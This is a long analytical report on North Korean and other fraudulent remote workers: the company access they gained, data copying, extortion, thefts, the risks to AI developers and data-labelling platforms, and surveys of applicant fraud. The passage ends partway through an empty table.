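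In March 2026, Microsoft wrote that attackers in general were experimenting with AI agents but that it had not seen them do so on a large scale. It gave unreliability and operational risk as the main reasons. It did describe one North Korean group, Coral Sleet, using agents to create fake company websites and to set up and test malware. Its examples of AI use by Jasper Sleet workers were closer to ordinary office tasks, such as getting help with an email or a piece of code.

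Agents became more common among hackers over the following months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what a typical attacker does. But the cases make Microsoft's remark a poor guide to the end of 2026, at least for hacking.

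Fraudulent employees have even more reason than hackers to adopt agents, because they don't have to find a way into a company. They receive written tasks and have permission to change the code. Honest developers use the same tools, so an agent's work would not by itself make an employer suspicious. An agent could therefore help a weak programmer hide some of the failings that managers complained about, and help a strong one hold more jobs.

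A worker who left a ticket to an AI agent would still have to attend meetings, and might have to explain the changes to a colleague the next morning with little time to consult a chatbot. A message in the Flare and IBM X-Force files seemed to advise putting off face-to-face meetings for as long as possible before quitting.

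## Access to code and company systems, and how it was used

Remote developers need access to the employer's systems before they can do any work. They normally get an email account and access to the office chat service and the company's code repositories, which store its programs and their earlier versions. They may also need an account with the cloud provider that runs the company's servers. Developers who trace faults often see customer records, and most hold credentials (passwords and digital keys) for other systems.

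Fraudulent workers in the Wangs' scheme accessed employers' source code, according to the US Justice Department. In other cases, workers administered web servers, saved office messages and controlled cryptocurrency. There is less evidence that they harvested credentials. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that workers could try to collect passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, but gave no example.

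Every employee has some access, so a fraudulent worker's log-in does not by itself show harm beyond the deception. The documented cases fall into four grades:

- **Access:** the employer let the worker into its systems.
- **Copying:** the worker moved data to a place the employer does not control.
- **Use:** the worker used the data or the access to steal or to extort money.
- **Lasting access:** the worker left malware or another hidden way back in.

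These grades describe how serious the proven conduct was, and a worker can skip some of them. The man KnowBe4 hired tried to load malware on the evening his laptop arrived, before he could copy anything. A worker who can move his employer's cryptocurrency can steal it without copying any data.

| Case | Furthest grade shown | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the security firm DTEX, 2025 | Access, some with administrator rights | Open investigations, described in an interview |
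| Three healthcare workers and one financial services worker, 2026 | Access | Examination of accounts or a laptop |
| A sales and marketing worker, August 2026 | Copying, by screen capture | Examination of a laptop |
| A worker at a small American technology agency, 2025 | Copying of an executive's messages | The worker's own files |
| A team with at least 135 invented identities | Copying of at least 48 codebases | The team's own files |
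| A Californian defence contractor, 2024 | Copying of export-controlled files | Court documents and facilitators' guilty pleas |
| Cryptocurrency firms in Atlanta and Serbia, 2022 | Use, by theft | Indictment |
| Employers of the 14 North Koreans charged in St. Louis | Use, by extortion | Indictment |
| KnowBe4, 2024 | Lasting access, attempted and stopped | The employer's own account |
| Unnamed companies, reported in 2026 | Malware in company networks | Government statement without a named case |

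### Administrator rights and shared log-ins

CyberScoop's *The North Korea worker problem is bigger than you think* (2025) describes the most powerful access. Mohan Koo, president of DTEX, said his firm had active investigations at 7 per cent of its customers. DTEX had a couple of hundred customers, so that is roughly 14 organisations. Some of the suspected workers could switch other employees' access on and off, install software and write code. An administrator with those rights might be able to set up a second account that would stay open after his own was closed.

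An open investigation is only a suspicion. DTEX sells tools for managing insider risk, so its customers may be unusually worried about it, and many are among the world's largest companies. The 7 per cent is therefore a poor guide to employers in general. DTEX also estimated that North Korean workers had got into thousands of critical infrastructure organisations, but CyberScoop reported no method for this estimate.

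DTEX observed that suspected workers' machines stayed logged in for six or seven days on average, and one for three weeks. It concluded that several people were sharing each remote session and working in shifts. An employer who approves access for one persona may therefore be admitting several people it has never interviewed. DTEX also said workers had used one company's systems to get into those of a trusted partner, but it did not name a case.

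Huntress reviewed six months of activity by the three healthcare workers who posed as Chinese nationals and had email and file accounts at an Australian company. Less than half of the activity fell within expected working hours. It peaked at midnight Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea but also within the working day in China and Australia.

The other two workers had jobs at separate financial services clients, and Huntress investigated both in August 2026. One man's laptop joined a home wireless network on 31 July. Less than five hours later, somebody connected a device that allowed remote control over the internet. The employer confirmed its suspicions after he refused to show the room he was in. The other worker was in sales and marketing and had started 13 days earlier. Huntress judged that this person was using a video service to capture the laptop's screen. The worker had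 also posted links to weekly company meetings, with their passwords, on a public website.

Huntress describes no extortion, sabotage or sale of data in these cases. That is only mildly reassuring for the two August workers, because investigators reached them within about two weeks after they started work. The healthcare case covers a longer period, but a recording made on someone's own computer could not have appeared in the logs.

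A job at one company can also give a worker access to others. GitLab, an American code-hosting company, examined private files that a North Korean worker, probably in Moscow, had stored on its service. In mid-2025 he got a job at a small American technology agency and was then contracted to five other organisations. He appeared to have administrator access to web servers used for the agency's clients, and perhaps access to an executive's Slack account. He had saved the executive's CV and message logs, and may have written to outsiders in the executive's name. GitLab could not tell whether the executive was helping him or he was taking control of the agency.

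### Forty-eight private codebases

GitLab's investigation, published in February 2026, also contains the clearest case of copied code. The headline of Biometric Update's *GitHub reveals how North Korean hackers create synthetic identities to infiltrate businesses* wrongly credits the work to GitHub, a competing service.

The investigators linked ten accounts or programmer identities to what was probably a small team of North Korean developers. The team began work in 2021 and was most active from late 2024 to mid-2025. It collected photographs from social media and AI image generators, blended them into new faces with an online face swap service, and put these on forged passports. The team then used software to run email and professional networking accounts in the invented names, make connections and approach possible clients. It also submitted the passports to networking sites to get its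 accounts verified, and succeeded in just over 40 per cent of attempts.

The number of identities is known because the team accidentally uploaded its database to GitLab in September 2024, along with the key needed to read the encrypted parts. The database held more than 73,000 business leads and 135 invented people, supposedly from 11 countries, most often Serbia. Work on the software increased sharply over the following three months, so the final number of identities was probably higher.

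A programmer working under so many names may sign one client's code with the name another client knows. To prevent this, the team built a tool that copied a client's repository, let developers work on the copy and returned their changes under the correct name. The team's records show that it used the tool on at least 48 private codebases. The tool was meant to protect the personas, but it also left the team with its own copy of each client's code.

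GitLab does not report that the team sold or published any of this code. The figure counts codebases, so the number of clients may be smaller. Freelance programmers also commonly need a copy of the code they have been hired to change. In January 2025, the FBI reported that workers had copied company repositories to their own profiles and personal cloud accounts, but noted that this was not uncommon among software developers. A company can sue or report a contractor who gave a real identity and misuses a copy, but it has little recourse if the identity was invented, as with the Serbian programmer.

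### Screen recording

The FBI's October 2026 finding that workers almost always copy data is based on the screen recordings that most of them must make for their managers. A recording captures whatever the worker opens, valuable or not, and could include source code, a colleague's message, a customer's details or a password.

Between January and April 2024, a worker in the Wangs' scheme accessed a defence contractor's laptop and files without authorisation and took technical data, some of it marked as export-controlled. An employer might detect this kind of targeted theft by finding that an employee had opened files unrelated to his job. Screen recording leaves much less for the employer to find, because the worker looks only at what his job requires and records it on his own device, which may be several connections away from the company's laptop.

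So an employer that finds no unusual download cannot conclude that its data stayed inside the company. Closing the worker's account does not remove the recordings, and material collected to monitor an employee could later be used to blackmail the company. The FBI does not report a case of such blackmail.

The bureau published no count of workers or recordings, so "almost always" is its general judgement from many investigations. The judgement is credible because the reason for recording is ordinary. For the same reason, copying alone is weak evidence that a worker intended to steal, since a worker with no such plan would still have months of a company's business recorded on his computer.

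### The Atlanta and Serbian thefts

The Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* gives the most detailed account of a worker turning access into money. Prosecutors allege that the four men travelled to the United Arab Emirates in October 2019 and worked there as a team. In about December 2020, Kim Kwang Jin used a stolen identity to get a developer job at a blockchain research company in Atlanta. In about May 2021, Jong Pong Ju, calling himself Bryan Cho, joined a virtual token company in Serbia. He later recommended a developer named Peter Xiao, who was actually another member of the team, and the company hired him too.

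Both companies came to trust the men and assigned them projects with access to cryptocurrency. In February 2022 Jong allegedly took about $175,000. In March Kim allegedly altered two of his employer's smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically, and took about $740,000. The men then sent the money through a service that mixes different people's funds to hide their origin, and moved it to accounts opened with fraudulent Malaysian documents.

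The detailed allegations in the Justice Department's June 2025 announcement divide the loss of more than $900,000 between the Atlanta company and a second company. The announcement's summary wrongly attributes the whole sum to the Atlanta company, and accounts of the case often make the same error. The defendants remain at large, and no court has tested the charges.

If the charges are true, Kim worked for about 15 months before he stole anything. The $740,000 he allegedly took equals more than six years of the usual $10,000 monthly quota. Few software jobs give a worker the chance to steal that much at once, so a cryptocurrency company faces a different risk from an insurer or a web agency. Both thefts happened before ChatGPT's release, and the men appear to have succeeded with stolen identities, forged papers and competent work.

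*Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributes direct thefts of hundreds of millions of dollars to workers hired by cryptocurrency companies. Prosecutors have alleged thefts on that scale by North Korean hackers, but the Atlanta and Serbian thefts together came to about $915,000. Supporting the larger figure would require a list of cases in which the thief was an employee.

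### Extortion with stolen code

In January 2025 the FBI reported that North Korean workers had held stolen data and code to ransom after companies discovered the workers, and that some had published the code. The timing makes sense if they came to earn a salary, since an earlier threat would have cost them their jobs and they had little left to lose once discovered.

Prosecutors had described similar conduct a month earlier in the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*. They allege that members of the St. Louis group stole source code and other sensitive information several times and demanded money to keep it private. When one employer refused, the worker published its information, and the company suffered hundreds of thousands of dollars in damage. The department did not say that the demands followed a worker's discovery or dismissal, so some workers may have threatened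 companies that still employed them.

Neither agency said how many companies received demands or how many paid. Later official statements add less than they seem to, because the Treasury Department's March 2026 mention of extortion and several Justice Department announcements refer readers to the FBI's 2025 warning. There is good evidence that extortion happens, but almost none about how often it does. A company that paid would have no reason to publicise it, so the known cases may be a small share of the total.

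### Malware and ways back in

The remote access software that lets someone abroad do the job also gives them a way into the company. DTEX found that the employer had often approved these tools, which made their use hard to tell from a normal first week's set-up. The company can close that route by disabling the account and recovering the laptop, but a hidden account or malware planted on a server could remain.

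Public evidence that workers leave behind backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, is weak. The Treasury Department wrote that workers had in some instances secretly introduced malware into company networks to extract sensitive information, but it named no companies and gave no dates. CSIS states that some groups install backdoors for later operations. Koo said he expected sabotage and planted backdoors in the future, and CyberScoop called the danger hypothetical. Koo had a commercial interest in stressing the threat and had investigators inside large companies, so it is informative that he did not describe it as already happening.

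Victims also notice some kinds of harm more easily than others. A company knows when its cryptocurrency is stolen or it receives a ransom demand, but it may never learn about a screen recording or a well-hidden backdoor. The small number of known backdoor cases could therefore mean that workers seldom plant them or that companies seldom find them.

### Links to North Korea's hacking groups

A worker with a company log-in could give North Korea's hackers access without a break-in, and some evidence connects such work to hacking. In July 2025 GitLab found the notes of an operator who was sending malware to software developers. He had listed more than 1,000 targets and recorded that 88 had run his malicious code. He also kept documents and code for contract software work, which suggests he was doing that work and hacking at the same time.

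Another operator, who controlled 21 personas, had a file on almost 8,000 employees of a large American hospitality company. It appeared to come from the company's personnel system and included identity document numbers. GitLab could not find the file in circulation elsewhere and thought he had obtained it through an intrusion or a one-off purchase. There is no evidence that he had worked for the company. The file may have been a source of identities to steal.

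The people and companies running the worker scheme may also link it to hacking and technology procurement. According to *From Laptops to Laundromats*, by the internet intelligence firm DomainTools, Song Kum Hyok coordinates identity theft and CV forgery for the scheme and was previously linked to operations by Andariel, a North Korean hacking group. DomainTools attributes part of his history to unspecified "intelligence archives". The Treasury Department also found that Amnokgang, which manages teams of workers abroad, procures military and commercial technology through its overseas networks. Amnokgang might know a buyer for stolen technical files, although the department did not accuse it of using its workers' access this way.

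These links show that people and organisations overlap, but not that any worker gave his employer's log-in to a hacking group that then used it. Neither the GitLab files nor the American indictments contain such a case.

Other evidence suggests that most teams concentrate on wages. One cell manager's files on GitLab included more than 120 documents that tracked each member's income against a target. His performance reviews from 2020 covered earnings, loyalty to the party and help with laundry and haircuts. GitLab's description of the reviews doesn't mention credit for stolen data. Microsoft also says that Jasper Sleet workers focus mainly on revenue, and it tracks them separately from other North Korean groups. Some of those groups, such as Moonstone Sleet, also seek fraudulent employment, so an employer cannot tell from the job application alone which kind of group sent it.

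The Justice Department made a similar distinction between worker schemes and cryptocurrency heists in November 2025, when it announced action against facilitators and the hacking group APT38. It said both types of scheme fund the same government. The four heists it listed, all from 2023, totaled about $382 million. The department attributed them to military hackers and did not suggest that a hired worker had given them access.

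The same caution applies to supply-chain attacks, in which hackers tamper with software that other companies build into their products. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes an attempt to compromise open-source software in this way. The hackers, whom the FBI identifies by names including APT38, also stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. They took over real people's messaging accounts and invited their contacts to fake video meetings, where they played recordings of earlier victims. They then faked a technical fault and persuaded the new victim to install a "fix" that contained malware. The hackers got in through genuine employees and software maintainers, so this campaign is not evidence that fraudulent hires carry out such attacks.

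ARY News' *North Korean hackers behind half of US tech cyber intrusions, CrowdStrike reveals* reports that Famous Chollima accounted for 47 per cent of state-backed activity against the technology sector between April 2025 and May 2026. That figure does not measure fraudulent hiring, because CrowdStrike uses the name Famous Chollima for operators who pose as recruiters as well as for those who pose as job applicants. CyberScoop reported that insiders featured in nearly 40 per cent of the Famous Chollima cases CrowdStrike responded to in 2024. If the proportion stayed similar, most of the group's later activity did not involve a fraudulent employee, though this is only a rough check because the two figures count different things.

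Some access has probably passed from workers to hackers, since both serve the same state and at least one person seems to have done both kinds of work. But the evidence does not suggest that the worker scheme is the usual way North Korean hackers gain access, and they have other methods that don't require months of interviews and daily meetings.

### What victims spent

A company that discovers a fraudulent employee has to find out what he opened, what he copied and whether he left anything behind. It must pay for this even if the answer turns out to be that he only did his job. Three American prosecutions give totals:

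| Scheme | Companies | Wages or revenue | Victims' costs | Average cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | More than $500,000 | About $125,000 |
| Erick Prince and others | More than 64 | More than $943,069 | More than $1 million | About $16,000 |
| Kejia and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | At least $3 million | About $30,000 |

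The totals come from Justice Department announcements on the Knoot, Prince and Wang cases, and the averages are rough because the company counts are minimums. The Wang total also includes legal fees and other damage, while the other two cover only checks and repairs.

The averages probably hide large differences between companies. Microsoft noted that prosecutors in the Prince case had traced at least $866,255 in revenue to only ten of the 64 or more companies. Those ten paid most of the known wages, and they may also have paid much of the repair costs, since a worker who stays longer leaves more to check. The St. Louis employer that refused to pay a ransom lost hundreds of thousands of dollars, many times the average in the Prince or Wang cases.

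Victims have recovered little of this through the sentences. The court ordered the Wangs to forfeit $600,000 they had received for their part in the scheme, and ordered Kejia Wang to pay $29,236.03 in restitution, about 1 per cent of what the scheme had cost its victims.

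## Fraudulent workers at AI companies

A few companies train the most capable language models, and many smaller start-ups sell tools that often run on those models. Labelling firms pay contractors around the world to prepare training data and grade models' answers. Manufacturers put AI into products such as defence equipment. The best-documented case of a fraudulent worker copying data from a company that develops AI involves one of these manufacturers, the Californian defence contractor that lost export-controlled files in 2024. Its secrets differ from those of a company that trains chatbots.

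The most sensitive asset at a company that trains large models is usually the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the company's knowledge.

### The defence contractor

The contractor was cleared for classified work, according to the Justice Department's *Nine Charged with Alleged Scheme to Generate Revenue for North Korean Government* (2025). The indictment (Justice Department, 2025), which calls the firm Company C, alleges that three impostors worked there as software engineers at the same time, each using an American's stolen identity and a forged driving licence and Social Security card.

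| Persona | Applied | Hired | Laptop went to | Wages paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jason" | 7 December 2023 | 9 January 2024 | New Jersey | $33,757 |
| "William D." | 7 December 2023 | 25 January 2024 | New York | $26,278 |
| "Christopher M." | 21 January 2024 | 21 February 2024 | California | $17,038 |

Jason had told the company he lived in California and William D. had said Georgia, but neither man's laptop went to the state he had named. Jason's stolen identity had already been used to get work at a semiconductor distributor in Massachusetts, which last paid him about two weeks before he applied to Company C.

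Kejia Wang received Jason's laptop and passed it to Zhenxing Wang, who installed two remote access programs on 19 January 2024. Between that day and 2 April, someone overseas used the laptop to download files from the company's servers, including technical data marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting military technology. Prosecutors do not accuse the other two personas of copying anything, and they do not say whether Jason's job required him to open the files.

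Company C dismissed "Christopher M." on 3 April, and the other two workers' wages stopped the next day. It had paid the three about $77,000, and repairs, legal fees and other losses cost it about $106,000.

The evidence that someone took the files is strong. Both Wangs pleaded guilty, and the US Justice Department repeated its account of the theft when a court sentenced them in April 2026. The eight overseas defendants remain at large. Prosecutors have not said who received the files, or mentioned an AI model, its weights or its training code. The technical data could have described the company's AI, since AI is part of what it makes, but the charges do not establish that.

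Prosecutors allege that the group looked for jobs at cleared defence contractors and invented personas to suit them. That suggests an interest in defence work, though perhaps only for the salaries. The number of applicants is weaker evidence of targeting, because a group that has just placed one worker at a company has good reason to send another. Christopher M., for example, applied to Company C 12 days after it hired Jason.

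### Interviews at AI firms and start-ups

The broadest evidence on AI firms comes from *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025). Conant and Tilley, who work for Okta, linked more than 130 identities to thousands of job interviews up to mid-2025. Only half of the organisations involved were in information technology. The rest were in sectors including finance, healthcare, public administration and professional services.

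Interviews at AI-focused organisations rose markedly from mid-2023. Conant and Tilley chart them by quarter but give no total in their text. They also group companies that only develop AI with companies that add AI to existing products, so readers cannot tell how many interviews took place at firms that train large models.

Okta thinks the workers were probably applying opportunistically, because interviews at AI firms seemed to rise in proportion to those firms' demand for engineers. If North Korea had directed workers towards AI, interviews in other sectors would probably have fallen as AI interviews rose, but Okta judged that the workers had not diverted effort from those sectors. At most 10 per cent of the candidates reached a second interview, although Okta is less confident in this figure than in its count of first interviews.

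Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, warned in December 2025 that North Korean applicants were increasingly seeking AI and machine learning jobs, according to ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025). *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025) reports that Schmidt attributed this to high salaries and the valuable data such employees can see.

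Schmidt described jobs, whereas Okta counted employers. These can differ, since an insurer may hire a machine learning engineer and an AI start-up may hire someone to maintain its website. KnowBe4's impostor joined an internal AI team and "Jo" applied to Nisos as an AI architect, but neither company trains large models.

The AI start-ups that have described fake applicants are mostly small security firms. Vidoc Security Lab encountered two candidates with swapped faces while hiring people to build its product, which fixes flaws in code, including code written by ChatGPT. Jessica Lyons of The Register, a technology news site, suggested that the men probably wanted to steal source code or other trade secrets, but Vidoc rejected both, so their motive was never confirmed.

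Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security start-up, recorded part of his interview with a suspected impostor. Moveris, a company that detects deepfakes, put the chance of a face swap at 95 per cent. IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026) quotes Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of iProov, who thought the incident looked more like a "low-effort attempt" than a North Korean plan to infiltrate a security company. The Moveris result applies only to the video and does not identify the applicant.

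Fortune (2025) quoted an unnamed start-up founder who said that about 95 per cent of the CVs he received came from North Koreans posing as Americans. He gave no basis for the figure, and it is unclear whether his company builds AI.

None of these start-ups reports hiring an impostor, but a start-up can also get workers through an agency. The staffing agency McKenzie investigated advertised AI automation and backend engineers to technology start-ups, and McKenzie alleges that it placed North Korean operatives with its clients. The client work McKenzie describes was on log-in products, not AI models.

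### Companies that train large models

Amazon trains its own large AI models and has disclosed more about fake applicants than similar companies have. It blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean attempts to get jobs between April 2024 and December 2025. That figure covers the whole company, including its shops and warehouses, and Amazon has not said how many of the attempts were for jobs working on its models.

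One impostor did get a company laptop. Amazon had outsourced a systems administrator's job to a staffing agency, which thought it had hired someone in Arizona, according to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. Security software detected that the worker's keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon, when a few dozen would be normal. Amazon monitored the laptop for a few days before acting.

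Schmidt stressed that Amazon had not hired any North Koreans directly, and the laptop had no access to sensitive data, according to HEAL Security. The agency's role explains how the man got through, but he still got onto Amazon's systems. Conant and Tilley similarly write that contractors work inside a client's systems, although the client may never have checked who they are.

The best-documented cases include no fraudulent hire at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's AI division. The closest case is a fake recruitment website that North Korean operators built to resemble a real hiring platform. According to a CNN report in the AI Incident Database, the site advertised a product manager's job connected with Claude, Anthropic's model, and the operators targeted job seekers with a harmful coding test, the same trick as in Contagious Interview. Kell instead describes the scheme as an attempt to get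 hired at major AI companies.

Such a website could still endanger an AI developer. An applicant to one AI company may already work at another, and may open the coding test on a computer that holds the current employer's passwords. The operators would then have a real employee's access without inventing a persona, passing an interview or setting up a laptop farm. CNN did not report that this had happened.

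### People who label data and grade answers

AI developers also rely on many contractors whom they never interview. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, pays people by the hour to label training data, write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of models' answers. Scale AI's customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to Nieman Lab.

Outlier pays more in rich countries than in poor ones, which has created a market for accounts. Someone in Kenya can earn a European wage by working through an account registered to a European. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters entered this market under invented names.

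One reporter, posing as a Spanish resident, met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted to open an Outlier account using the reporter's identity. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photograph of an identity document, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed the identity check.

They also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller took $70, then another $30, then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. Some of this trade is therefore fraud against the buyers, and the sellers' claims about volume may be exaggerated.

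The reporters then advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40 per cent of its earnings. One man who replied said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him half of the earnings. Another man said he managed a team in Kenya and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If that is true, Outlier was catching many false accounts, and one person had run dozens of them.

Briefly's *AI training is booming* reports that a Business Insider investigation found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts on such platforms, and that Facebook had removed about 40 of the groups. Scale AI's internal records showed that it had fought the practice and restricted users from some countries. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain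 that the person who signed up was doing the work.

AlgorithmWatch suspected that some of the sellers belonged to criminal networks, but reported no link with North Korea. The low pay makes a large North Korean presence unlikely. A worker who kept half of $35 an hour would have to work about 19 hours a day to meet the usual quota of $10,000 a month.

The main risk to AI developers is probably bad training data. A grader who lacks the claimed qualifications may approve wrong answers, and the developer may train its next model on those judgements. A contractor could also approve wrong answers deliberately, although the people AlgorithmWatch found wanted to be paid and worried that poor work would get their accounts suspended.

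### What each job gives access to

Fraudulent workers mostly seek jobs as software developers. At a company that trains large models, a developer who works on the website, phone app or billing system can usually do the job without access to the model weights, because the developer's code queries the model much as a customer's does. The job may still give access to product code, passwords for other systems and perhaps customers' conversations.

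Smaller companies tend to separate these duties less, because one engineer may look after everything. But a start-up that sells a tool based on another company's model often has no weights of its own. An impostor there could still take its code, its customers' data and the digital keys that give it paid access to the model.

A contractor's access depends on the contract. An administrator hired through an agency may control servers, although the one at Amazon apparently had a laptop with little on it. Someone who grades answers sees prompts and replies, possibly from an unreleased model. That person could learn what the model can do and copy its replies, but could not obtain the model itself.

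Research engineers have the most sensitive access, because testing and modifying models requires training code, the results of earlier experiments and often the weights. But they are harder to impersonate, since their interviewers are specialists who will probably work with them every day. A fraud team would need someone with real research skills, or someone who could fake them on calls for months.

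The North Korean worker scheme's usual practices threaten an AI developer's methods more than its model weights. Most of the workers record their screens for their managers, and these recordings would capture training code, experiment results and colleagues' discussions. They would not capture the weights, which are a vast list of numbers that nobody reads. A model with a trillion of these numbers, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Uploading that much over a home connection at 20 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days, and a company that monitors outgoing data could notice.

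An employee can steal an AI company's trade secrets without using a false name. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan* accuses Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked at Google under his own name, of taking seven categories of trade secrets about AI. Identity checks may keep out impostors, but they cannot stop this kind of theft. Only limits on what each employee can open and copy protect the company against both impostors and employees who use their real names.

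### Why there are no known thefts of weights

No case that investigators have documented in detail shows a fraudulent worker reaching model weights, a large AI developer's training code or an unreleased model. The strongest reason to think this may still have happened is that employers have good reasons to keep quiet. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, experts say many companies that discover an impostor do not announce it, partly because they fear liability for paying a North Korean. A company that sells AI to governments and banks would also have to explain the failure to its customers.

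Companies that publicly report fraudulent workers tend to describe cases that did little harm. KnowBe4 lost no data, and Amazon's impostor had no access to anything sensitive. A company that had lost its training code would be much less likely to disclose the loss.

Court files also omit victims' names. The scheme in the Massachusetts indictment deceived more than 100 employers, but the indictment describes only four in detail and identifies them by letter. An AI developer could be among the others. Still, prosecutors highlighted the defence contractor in every announcement of the case, so they would probably have highlighted a stolen AI model if they had known about one.

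The absence of reports is better evidence against some events than others. Outsiders would probably have noticed if a worker had stolen a major model's weights and published them after a company refused to pay, as one of the St. Louis defendants allegedly did with an employer's information. But even the company might not know if a worker had recorded a few months of training code on a private computer. North Korean workers have very likely applied to the largest AI developers, because they apply for remote software jobs almost indiscriminately.

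## Applicant fraud without a state behind it

Employers also encounter impostors who don't work for a government. Some candidates pay a more skilled person to take their interview, and some workers rent a stranger's account on a freelance site. These practices are older than ChatGPT, and they require less AI than North Korean schemes because the people involved can often use a genuine name and face.

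### Paid proxies and rented accounts

A candidate who lacks the skills for a job can hire a proxy to attend the interview, then start work himself. Business Insider reported that this "bait and switch" seemed particularly common in IT, where it can give an unqualified person access to critical systems. In other fields it mostly involved junior jobs, which one recruiter said a new hire could do for a while with the help of Google. A North Korean team's stand-in, by contrast, may have to attend meetings for as long as the job lasts.

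cendyne.dev's *Sketchy Job Interviews* (2022), a blog post published two months before ChatGPT's release, describes an email inviting its author to interview on behalf of other people. It also describes how Connor Tumbleson caught a group of people impersonating him to get somebody a job under his name. Neither scheme could have relied on ChatGPT.

Recruiters sometimes deceive their clients too. *6 Charged in Recruiting Scam Which Put US Troops at Risk* (Burns, 2021) reports that an American grand jury indicted six recruiters in April 2021 for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. They had worked for a subcontractor on a $750 million government contract to send qualified linguists to Afghanistan. The case shows that recruiters may have a motive to cheat, but it is weak evidence that agencies place one person under another's name. The staffing agency McKenzie investigated is a closer match, but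 McKenzie calls it a front for a North Korean cell. It is hard to find a well-documented case of an agency doing this with no link to North Korea.

Account rental is better documented. The fullest evidence is on the trade in Outlier accounts, which AlgorithmWatch's reporters entered and found no link to a state. A renter does not need a forged document or a face swap if the account's owner has already passed the identity check.

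There is much less evidence about ordinary criminals who take a remote job to steal. According to *Most Fraudulent Hires Receive Credentials Before Detection* (Coker, 2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency updated its insider-threat guide in September 2026 and highlighted the use of AI tools to get remote IT jobs with privileged access. But the clearest alleged thefts by fraudulent employees, at the cryptocurrency firms in Atlanta and Serbia, led to charges against North Koreans. Ordinary thieves may see little point in weeks of interviews when there are quicker ways to steal.

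### Where AI help becomes identity fraud

A candidate commits identity fraud when the person who interviews or does the job is not who the employer believes they are. Secretly using a chatbot may be cheating, but it is not identity fraud, because the employer still gets the person it chose.

| Practice | Name on the application | Who attends the interview | Who does the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed AI help | Candidate's own | Candidate, prompted by a model | Candidate |
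| Proxy interview | Candidate's own | Paid proxy | Candidate |
| Lent identity | Lender's own | Lender | Somebody else |
| Rented account | Account owner's | Often nobody | Renter |
| Persona | Invented or stolen | Worker or stand-in | Worker or a freelancer |

A background check on the name would find nothing wrong in the first four rows. AI also lets an unqualified candidate who once had to pay a proxy (the second row) read out a model's answers instead (the first row), which is cheaper. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, describes this kind of hidden help in *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* and says the industry calls it "skillfishing".

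Ordinary AI use is common among job applicants. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) reports that 39 per cent of 3,290 candidates surveyed in late 2024 had used AI while applying. Of those users, just over half had it write text for a CV, and 29 per cent, or about 11 per cent of all candidates, had it write answers to assessment questions. FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing* reports that 78 per cent of more than 1,500 job seekers surveyed in Britain, Ireland and Germany used AI to tailor their applications at least some of the time.

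Checkr, an American company that sells background checks, asked 3,000 managers what should disqualify a candidate. AI-made work samples worried them most, followed closely by impersonation, and many also objected to AI-generated answers in interviews (Patterson, 2025, *The Hiring Hoax*). Any of these is a good reason to reject a candidate, but survey results that combine them as "fraud" cannot show how many applicants were not who they claimed to be.

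*An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), a survey of 1,200 American job seekers by the hiring software company Greenhouse, found that 36 per cent had used AI to change their "appearance, voice, or background" in a video interview. The survey's question has the same problem, since blurring the background would count. Of those who had done it, 37 per cent, or about 13 per cent of all the job seekers, wanted to hide their physical appearance or identity traits, though they may still have been honest about their names.

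### What candidates and employers report

In the second quarter of 2025, 6 per cent of 3,000 candidates (about 180 people) surveyed by Gartner, an American research and advisory company, admitted to interview fraud, which Gartner defined as "either posing as someone else or having someone else pose as them". An earlier Gartner report put the figure at 7 per cent, according to Greenhouse's *Mitigate rising candidate fraud through identity verification* (2026), so the two surveys give no sign of a rise.

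Gartner's release does not give the wording of the question. Some candidates will have falsely denied impersonation, which lowers the figure, and careless answers raise it. If two in every 100 respondents admitted to impersonation by mistake, they would account for a third of the 6 per cent.

Surveys of employers give higher figures, but most of the companies that run them sell products or services to counter fraud. Checkr, HireRight and iprospectcheck sell background checks, HYPR sells identity verification, GetReal Security sells protection against deepfakes, and Greenhouse's software includes a fraud detection tool. HRTech Cube's *HireRight 2025 Report Reveals Identity Fraud, Candidate Discrepancies*, iprospectcheck's *Know Before You Hire* (2026) and Security Magazine cover three of the surveys. *Candidate Fraud Isn't a Screening Problem* (Staney, 2026) reports Checkr's latest results.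 iHire, which runs job boards, is the exception. *Fraud hits employer-jobseeker trust in hiring, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) gives the results of iHire's survey but not its sample size.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Sells fraud checks |
|---|---|---|---|
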